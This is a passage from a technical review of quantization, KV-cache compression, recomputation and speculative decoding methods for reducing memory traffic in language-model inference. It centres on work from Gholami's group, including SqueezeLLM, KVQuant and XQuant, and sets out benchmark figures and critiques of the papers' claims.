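Shen, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Q-BERT*, applied the method to BERT, the text encoder from Gholami's later measurements. They found that a layer's curvature could vary widely from one tenth of the training data to another, so they ranked layers by the mean plus the standard deviation of their curvature. They also split each layer into 128 groups with separate scales. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, BERT scored 93.00 percent at 32 bits. Plain 3-bit rounding with retraining cut this to 82.86, while Q-BERT scored 92.54 at 3 bits. Most of that gain came from the groups, since every layer had the same number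 of bits. At a uniform 2 bits Q-BERT fell to 84.63, but giving the sensitive layers 3 bits raised it to 92.08.

Q-BERT also exposed a weak point in the theory. The formula assumes the model is at a minimum of the loss, but the BERT model trained for SQuAD, a question-answering test, was not, because it had strongly negative curvature in some directions. Shen and colleagues expected quantization to hurt this model more than the others, but the evidence is mixed. With a mixture of 2 and 4 bits, it lost 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 on the other three tasks. With 2 and 3 bits, the loss was larger on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, than on SQuAD.

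The assumption is also doubtful for large language models because developers usually stop training them while the loss is still falling. The method may work anyway because rounding moves weights up about as often as down, so the gradient terms tend to cancel while the squared terms always add up.

*ADAHESSIAN* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) used estimated curvature during training to take larger steps where the loss is flat. It beat the popular optimizer Adam by 5.55 points on ImageNet with a small ResNet. But in *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami and colleagues concede that current second-order methods need three to four times as much memory.

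### SqueezeLLM

In *SqueezeLLM*, Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023) extended curvature-based quantization to language models. Gholami was one of three equal first authors. The team designed the method around the memory wall, reasoning that if memory limits decoding speed, the weights should be as small as possible even if that adds some arithmetic.

This removes the main reason for an even grid. Evenly spaced values allow fast integer arithmetic, but SqueezeLLM multiplies in 16 bits anyway. Each 3-bit code can therefore point to any of eight values in a small lookup table, and each output channel has its own table. To choose the eight values, SqueezeLLM sorts the channel's weights into eight clusters and minimizes:

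Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − Q(wᵢ))²

Fᵢ is an estimate of the curvature for weight i. Computing it takes only ordinary gradients. The model processes 100 sample texts, and Fᵢ is the average of weight i's squared gradient across those texts. Suppose two weights, 0.1 and 0.5, have to share one value. Their plain average is 0.3, but if the first weight is nine times as sensitive as the second, the best shared value is 0.14. Using 0.14 instead of 0.3 reduces the weighted error by almost two thirds.

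Outliers still make weights harder to store in fewer bits, because they stretch a layer's range so far that nearly all its weights sit within about a tenth of it. SqueezeLLM moves the most extreme 0.4 percent of weights and the most sensitive 0.05 percent into a separate sparse matrix, which stores only the nonzero entries, at 16 bits, and their positions. The chip multiplies the input by both matrices and adds the results.

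Kim and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), on a collection of web pages called C4. They also timed the writing of 128 tokens for one user on an Nvidia A6000 GPU. GPTQ in the table is a rival method that other researchers published in 2022. For LLaMA-7B:

| Method | Average bits | Perplexity | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
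|---|---|---|---|---|
| No quantization | 16 | 7.08 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| GPTQ | 3 | 9.55 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| SqueezeLLM, clustering only | 3.02 | 7.75 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| SqueezeLLM with sparse matrix | 3.24 | 7.56 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Plain rounding to an even 3-bit grid gave a perplexity of 28.26, so clustering accounted for most of the improvement. Using a separate scale for every 128 weights lowers GPTQ's perplexity to 7.89 but raises its size to 3.24 bits per weight. At equal size, SqueezeLLM's perplexity is therefore about 0.3 lower. At 4 bits the methods differ little, with perplexities of 7.21 for clustering alone and 7.43 for GPTQ.

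The results don't support the abstract's claim that the compression is "lossless" down to 3 bits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, five Vicuna models (chat versions of LLaMA) lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points at 3.24 bits. They had scored only 39 to 50 percent before compression, and guessing gives 25. At about 4.3 bits, none lost more than 0.7 points and three did slightly better than the originals, so "lossless" is a fair description of the 4-bit compression.

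Generation also sped up less than the simple theory predicts. With clustering alone, memory use fell 4.4-fold, but generation became only 2.1 times as fast. An A6000 can read 768 billion bytes per second, so reading the model 128 times takes at least 2.1 seconds at 16 bits and 0.5 seconds at 3 bits. Both runs took about a second longer than these minimums. For LLaMA-13B, the gap was about 1.5 seconds at either precision. Some fixed amount of time, probably spent launching many small operations, doesn't shrink with the weights. For the same reason, the fourfold speedup in the H100 example is an upper limit.

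### Integer arithmetic, missing data and pruning

Some processors can only do integer arithmetic. In *I-BERT*, Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021) made a Transformer run on integers alone by using quadratic approximations for functions that normally need floating-point arithmetic, such as softmax. On an Nvidia T4 GPU, the 8-bit version ran 2.4 to 4.0 times as fast as the 32-bit one. The speedup over a 16-bit version would probably have been smaller.

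A company that quantizes a customer's model may not have permission to see the training data. *ZeroQ* (Cai, Yao and colleagues, 2020) generates substitute images by adjusting random noise until the averages and spreads it produces inside the network match those stored during training. ResNet50 lost only 0.05 points of accuracy at 8 bits with this method. The stored statistics come from batch normalization, which standard Transformers lack, so the method does not transfer directly to language models. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) survey later methods in *Zero-shot Quantization*.

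Pruning removes parts of a model instead of shortening its numbers. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used the same curvature formula to choose which attention heads and other units to remove. It pruned BERT in under three minutes without retraining, making the model up to 1.56 times as fast with less than a 1 percent drop in accuracy.

### Low-precision weights in 2026

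Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, call quantization the most widely deployed software method for reducing the load on hardware. They list GPTQ among the main ways to store weights in 3 or 4 bits. GPTQ, like HAWQ, relies on second derivatives, so the principle behind HAWQ is in common use even where HAWQ's code isn't.

Recent chips also support arithmetic in fewer bits. Patel and Singh describe 8-bit floating-point formats as standard on recent hardware for both training and inference, and Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 also do 4-bit arithmetic. Doing arithmetic in 4 bits is harder than storing weights in 4 bits, because the chip must also shorten the activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer. In models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, some activations are around 100 times larger than typical ones, which makes a simple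 rounding grid too coarse for the rest, as the outlier did in the four-number example. Several newer methods shift the outliers into the weights or spread them out before rounding.

For open models, 4 bits is at least a normal planning assumption, as in Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6.

### How much further can the bits go?

Accuracy becomes a serious problem below 4 bits. Gholami and colleagues wrote in 2024 that 4-bit inference was "relatively easy" and that anything lower was still being actively researched. Newer models may also tolerate rounding less well, so results on the LLaMA models of 2023 could understate the harm today. The 2021 survey attributed this tolerance partly to networks having more weights than they needed. By Patel and Singh's count, Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, and a model that has learned more per weight probably has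 less spare capacity.

Someone with a fixed amount of memory can choose between a small model at high precision and a large one at low precision, so they need to compare those two, not a single model before and after its precision is reduced. In the SqueezeLLM tests, LLaMA-30B at 3 bits used 12.5 GB and had a perplexity of 6.37, while LLaMA-7B at 16 bits used 12.7 GB and had a perplexity of 7.08. The larger model was clearly better for about the same memory, but it took 4.0 seconds to generate 128 tokens instead of 3.2.

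A more basic objection is that there are only so many bits to remove. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts memory traffic to a quarter, and going on to 1 bit, if a model still worked at that precision, would cut it to a quarter again. The growth rates in *AI and Memory Wall* imply that the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth grows 1.9× every two years. At that rate, going from 16 bits to 4 offsets a little over four years of growth, and going all the way to 1 bit offsets about nine. Pruning is limited too. Gholami and colleagues put the limit at about 30 percent of neurons, or 80 percent of individual weights in scattered positions, a pattern that GPUs can hardly exploit.

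The objection is correct that quantization gives a one-time gain, but the gap will probably grow more slowly than the objection implies, because chipmakers, like model developers, have few bits left to remove.

Answers can also get faster while the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth widens. With 4-bit weights, a GB300 could read the 8-billion-weight model 2,000 times per second, against 210 for an H100 with 16-bit weights, so its maximum speed for a single user is nearly ten times as high. At those speeds, the GB300 would use about 0.2 percent of its 4-bit arithmetic capacity and the H100 0.3 percent of its 16-bit capacity, so the gap is wider on the GB300 by Gholami's measure.

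Shrinking the weights also leaves the KV cache the same size. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 8B needs 17.2 GB of cache, stored at 16 bits, for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. The cache becomes larger than the weights after about 122,000 tokens if the weights are 16-bit, but after about 30,000 if they are 4-bit. Beyond that point, most of the data the chip reads for each new token is cache.

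## Reducing memory traffic while text is generated

The KV cache takes up even more room in some older models than in Llama 3 8B. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes per number:

2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 524,288 bytes, or 0.5 MiB per token

At that rate, the cache for 131,072 tokens would need 64 GiB, about five times as much as the weights. With half as many tokens, an H100 takes about 10 milliseconds per token to read the cache and 4 to read the 16-bit weights. Storing the weights in 4 bits cuts the total from 14 milliseconds to 11.

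Newer models have smaller caches. In grouped-query attention, several query heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) share one set of keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B stores 0.13 MB per token, a quarter of what Llama-2-7B stores. DeepSeek-V2, a much larger model, stores only 0.07 MB because it compresses keys and values into one short vector. But the cache grows with every token, and a 128,000-token conversation with Llama-3-70B takes up 42 GB.

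### KVQuant

The obvious remedy is to quantize the cache as well. This is harder than quantizing weights, because the numbers do not exist until the model is running. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *KVQuant*, a project Gholami co-wrote, got a cache down to 3 bits in four main steps:

1. **Separate scales for each key channel.** Each of the 4,096 positions in a key vector is a channel, and a few channels hold large numbers for nearly every token. A scale that covers one token has to stretch to fit them, so KVQuant gives each channel its own scale, computed in advance from sample texts. Values have no such fixed pattern and get one scale per token.
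2. **Rounding before position encoding.** Llama models mark a token's position by rotating pairs of key channels through an angle that depends on the position. The rotation mixes large channels with small ones. KVQuant rounds the keys first and applies the rotation after reading them back.
3. **Uneven levels.** As in SqueezeLLM, the allowed values sit where they do the least harm to the model's output. Looking them up takes extra arithmetic, which costs little while the chip is waiting for memory.
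4. **Outliers kept apart.** The most extreme 1 percent of numbers in each vector stay at 16 bits in a sparse matrix.

KVQuant also keeps the first token at 16 bits, because models pay it a lot of attention whatever it says. Subtracting the reported gains one by one gives these perplexities for LLaMA-7B on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles:

| 3-bit cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain rounding, one scale per token | 10.87 |
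| With one scale per key channel | 7.05 |
| With rounding before position encoding | 6.23 |
| With uneven levels | 5.94 |
| With outliers kept apart | 5.75 |
| *16-bit cache, for comparison* | *5.68* |

Most of the improvement came from choosing which numbers share a scale. The final cache for 128,000 tokens took up 13.3 GB instead of 64 GB, a 4.8-fold reduction.

The paper's best-known claim, that LLaMA-7B could handle a million tokens on one 80 GB GPU, is weaker. It relies on a 2-bit cache without separately stored outliers, which raised perplexity to 7.23. It also means only that the cache fits in memory, since LLaMA-7B can't usefully process a text that long. Compressing the cache can also do damage that doesn't show up in perplexity. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, a version of Llama-2-7B scored 56.4 with a 16-bit cache, 53.7 with the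 3-bit one, and 36.5 with a 2-bit one, even with outliers stored separately at 2 bits.

With a 4-bit cache, the attention multiplications ran only 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast, although they read less than a third as much data. *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains more generally that converting numbers back takes time, and that a smaller cache speeds up the whole system only if the software can hide that work. The survey lists 22 ways to quantize a cache, some averaging little more than 1 bit per number. It says that methods commonly use a separate scale for each key channel and for each token's values. Credit for that idea belongs to both KVQuant and KIVI, which other researchers developed at the same time.

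### Recomputing instead of storing

Gholami's group has also tried rematerialization, recomputing a value when it is needed instead of keeping it in memory. They first used it for training, where a network runs forward through its layers and then backward to compute gradients. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, so software normally keeps all of them.

Jain, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Checkmate*, wrote a program that deletes some activations and computes them again later. It divides a training step into stages and gives each activation two yes-or-no variables per stage: whether to keep it and whether to recompute it. A solver then minimizes

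Σ Cᵢ × Rₜᵢ

where Cᵢ is the time needed to compute activation i, and Rₜᵢ is 1 if the program computes it in stage t and 0 if not. Memory use has to stay under a fixed limit at every point. The gradients are mathematically the same as before, so the model loses no accuracy.

Gholami and colleagues cite Checkmate for cutting training memory by up to 5× with 20 percent more computation. Checkmate's main figure is for batch size. MobileNet, an image classifier, could in theory train on batches 5.1 times as large with at most one extra forward pass. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so that limit allows about a third more computation. U-Net, which labels the regions of an image, needed a smaller memory saving. A batch of 32 would have taken 23 GB, but it fit on a 16 GB GPU with less than 10 percent overhead.

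#### XQuant

*XQuant*, from August 2025, applies the same idea to the KV cache. Each layer computes its keys and values by multiplying its input X by two weight matrices:

K = X × W_k and V = X × W_v

XQuant stores X, the input to each attention layer, and recomputes the keys and values from it whenever the model needs them. In Llama-2-7B, X is the same size as the keys and the same size as the values, so storing only X halves the memory. Rounding X also reduces accuracy less than rounding the keys and values. At 4 bits, XQuant uses about 7.7 times less memory than a 16-bit cache of keys and values, and raises Llama-2-7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 5.47 to 5.54. Rounding the keys and values directly to 2 bits takes slightly more memory than XQuant and raises perplexity to 6.42.

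A second version, XQuant-CL, relies on each layer of a Transformer changing its input only a little. It stores the differences between successive layers' inputs and keeps a running total to rebuild each input. On the same test, it cuts memory use by 10× while raising perplexity by 0.01, or by 12.5× while raising it by 0.1. For the larger Llama-2-13B, perplexity rises by 0.23 at the 12.5× setting.

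These savings are in memory capacity. XQuant-CL saves much less memory traffic, because at every layer it has to read the running total, at 4 bits per number, as well as the stored difference. With 2-bit differences, it reads 6 bits per number of X, against 4 bits for plain XQuant. A key and value at 16 bits each take 32 bits, so the reduction is about 5×, before counting the traffic from writing the updated total back.

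#### Adapting XQuant to grouped-query attention

In Llama-3.1-8B, X has 4,096 numbers per token, but the key and value have only 1,024 each. Storing X would therefore double the memory. XQuant gets around this by factoring each weight matrix in advance with a singular value decomposition:

W_k = U_k × Σ_k × B_kᵀ

It stores X × U_k, which has 1,024 numbers, and multiplies by the other two factors to recover the key. It handles the values the same way. This loses no information apart from rounding, but the stored data is now the same size as an ordinary KV cache at the same precision.

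XQuant's only remaining benefit is that it tolerates rounding better, and on Llama-3.1-8B this improves accuracy less than one extra bit of precision would. XQuant reaches a perplexity of 6.43 at 3 bits, while direct rounding gives 6.59 at 3 bits and 6.31 at 4. With the first three layers kept at 4 bits, XQuant at 2 bits roughly matches KVQuant. XQuant-CL is more accurate than either, but its running total still has 4,096 numbers per token. At 4 bits, reading that total alone moves twice as much data as reading a 4-bit KV cache.

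#### Does the extra arithmetic pay?

Checkmate recomputes an activation about once per training step. XQuant has to recompute the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every new token. For Llama-2-7B with 10,000 tokens in the cache:

4 × 10,000 × 4,096² × 32 layers ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ operations

An H100 needs about 22 milliseconds for that recomputation, compared with 1.6 milliseconds to read the ordinary 16-bit cache. XQuant's analysis counts the operations the same way but assumes a slower H100, on which the times would be 28 and 2.6 milliseconds. It also assumes that the chip can recompute keys and values while it loads the weights, so some of the work adds no time. On that assumption, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck above about 2,300 tokens. At that length, the 16-bit cache is so small compared with the weights that removing it entirely would speed up generation by less than 10 percent.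 The 2,300-token limit applies to the combined total for all users in a batch, because each has a separate cache to rebuild.

XQuant acknowledges that recomputation may slow generation on today's hardware, and it reports no measured speedup. It assumes that arithmetic speed will keep growing faster than memory bandwidth. For each cached token, a layer of width d needs 4d² operations to rebuild a key and value that take 4d bytes to read. Recomputing is therefore faster only if the chip can do more than d operations in the time it takes to read one byte. This ratio, called the chip's ridge point, would have to exceed 4,096 for Llama-2-7B, and the H100's is 295. If the ratio grew 1.9× every two years, as Gholami's hardware trend implies, it would reach 4,096 in about eight years.

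Even that comparison is too favorable to XQuant, because the realistic alternative is a quantized cache. Reading a 4-bit KV cache takes a quarter as long as reading a 16-bit one, which raises the required ridge point to about 16,000. The ridge point for 8-bit arithmetic barely changed between the H100 and the GB300.

Recomputation takes much less work in models with grouped-query attention. The threshold against a 16-bit cache falls to 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B, and XQuant's analysis finds that, for up to 40,600 tokens, the chip can finish recomputing in the time it takes to load the weights. But for these models, XQuant reads no less data than an ordinary cache of the same precision. XQuant currently makes most sense where memory capacity is short and speed matters less.

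Recomputing the cache is more promising when the alternative is fetching it over a slow link. The H100's PCI Express connection carries about 64 GB per second in each direction (128 in total), so the chip can do about 15,500 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from the computer's main memory. That is well above the 4,096 that recomputation needs for Llama-2-7B. Jiang and colleagues describe a system, KVPR, that recomputes part of the cache on the GPU while the rest arrives from the CPU.

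### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt, so each read of the large model's weights produces more tokens. If the draft has four tokens and the large model accepts each one 90 percent of the time, a check yields 4.1 tokens on average (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66), where the 1 is the token the large model always supplies itself. The large model does no less arithmetic per token, but it reads its weights about a quarter as often.

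In *Speculative Decoding with Big Little Decoder*, Kim, Mangalam and colleagues (2023) split text generation between a small model and a large one. The small model generates tokens until its confidence in the next one drops below a threshold, and then the large model takes over. The large model also checks the tokens already drafted. If a token differs enough from the large model's prediction, the large model replaces it and discards everything after it. On an Nvidia T4 GPU, this made translation and summarization up to 1.85 times as fast with no loss of quality, or up to 2.12 times as fast with a quality loss of about one point.

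Because the method lets small disagreements with the large model stand, the text can differ from what that model would have produced alone. At about the same time, two other groups published related methods whose random acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities exactly. Kim and colleagues argued that their own rules gave a better trade-off between speed and quality.

Small draft models have trouble with long texts. They follow them poorly, so the large model rejects more of their tokens, and they need a KV cache of their own. Tiwari, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *QuantSpec*, had the large model draft for itself, using 4-bit weights and a 4-bit cache. To avoid storing the cache twice, QuantSpec splits each 8-bit number into two 4-bit parts:

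8-bit code = 16 × upper part + lower part

QuantSpec reads only the upper part of each cached value when drafting tokens, and both parts when checking them. It keeps the newest tokens at 16 bits until the large model has checked them, so it can drop a rejected token without repacking the cache.

Tiwari and colleagues tested QuantSpec with one user on A6000 GPUs. The large model accepted about 90 to 94 percent of the drafted tokens, and generation was 1.35 times as fast with 4,000 tokens of context and 2.49 times as fast with 128,000. Rival methods that draft from a shortened cache were less reliable. In summaries of legal documents, the large model accepted 56 percent of the tokens drafted by one such method, SnapKV, and 91 percent of those drafted by QuantSpec.

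Speculation probably produced only part of that 2.49×. The baseline appears to use a 16-bit cache, and for a model the size of Llama-2-7B, switching to an 8-bit cache would by itself cut memory traffic at that length by a factor of about 1.7.

Speculative decoding can use one read of the KV cache to check several drafted tokens, because they all belong to the same conversation. Batching can't save these reads, because different users can't share a cache. The benefit of speculative decoding shrinks when a server has enough users to keep its arithmetic units busy, since checking tokens that it later rejects then takes time away from other work.

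### Reading less of the cache

Multipole Attention is one of two 2025 methods from Gholami's group for models that write long chains of reasoning. It groups similar keys into clusters. For each new token, the model compares the token's query with the center of each cluster, reads individual keys and values only in the most relevant clusters, and uses averages for the rest. This reduces memory traffic but not the cache's size. Unlike methods that delete tokens, it keeps at least a rough version of every token.

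ETS is for tree search, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones. Branches that split off late share most of their text, and so most of their KV cache. ETS favors sets of branches that share much of their cache and drops branches that repeat another's ideas, while trying to keep enough variety to find the right answer.

### What serving systems use in 2026

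Singh describes paging as the default in production. With paging, a server divides the KV cache into small blocks and assigns them as a conversation grows. Older systems reserved space for the longest possible answer and wasted 60 to 80 percent of their cache memory, while paging wastes less than 4 percent. Paging makes room for more users but does not reduce the data read for each token.

Reusing and moving caches has become important for coding agents. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) tested servers on recorded coding sessions. In the runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input repeated earlier turns, so a server can reuse their cache. With 196 sessions at once, a server of Nvidia B200 chips held the cache for 73 percent of the reusable text in HBM and for almost 20 percent in ordinary DRAM. A B300 server, which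 has 50 percent more HBM, held the cache for 91 percent in HBM with 384 sessions.

Speculative decoding is also in regular use. The B200 initially performed poorly on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Quilici and colleagues blame software that couldn't combine speculative decoding with splitting the model's layers across chips. Research on QuantSpec's approach continues in *Memory-Efficient Speculative Decoding with Quantized Draft KV Cache* (November 2026), which cites QuantSpec.

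Model designers have meanwhile changed the models themselves so that they need a smaller cache. Besides sharing or compressing keys and values, some now replace attention in part of the model. Qwen3.5, for example, has layers whose stored state stays the same size regardless of text length. There is little public evidence that commercial services use KVQuant or XQuant specifically. Xu, Khaira and Singh (2026) conclude in *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* that no single technique is always best, because the choice depends on the hardware, text length and kind of work.

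### Fewer calls and smaller models

An agent can also reduce memory traffic by calling a model less often or by using a smaller one. LLMCompiler (2023), another project from Gholami's group, reduces the number of calls. Many agents call the model again after every tool result, but LLMCompiler has the model plan its tool calls in advance and runs independent ones at the same time. TinyAgent (2024) trains small models to operate the apps on a laptop and shortens prompts by including only the tools a request is likely to need. Plan-and-Act (2025) mainly aims to improve planning. It trains one model to write a plan for a web task and uses another to carry it out, which can help an agent finish more tasks but does not in itself reduce the memory traffic of running either model.
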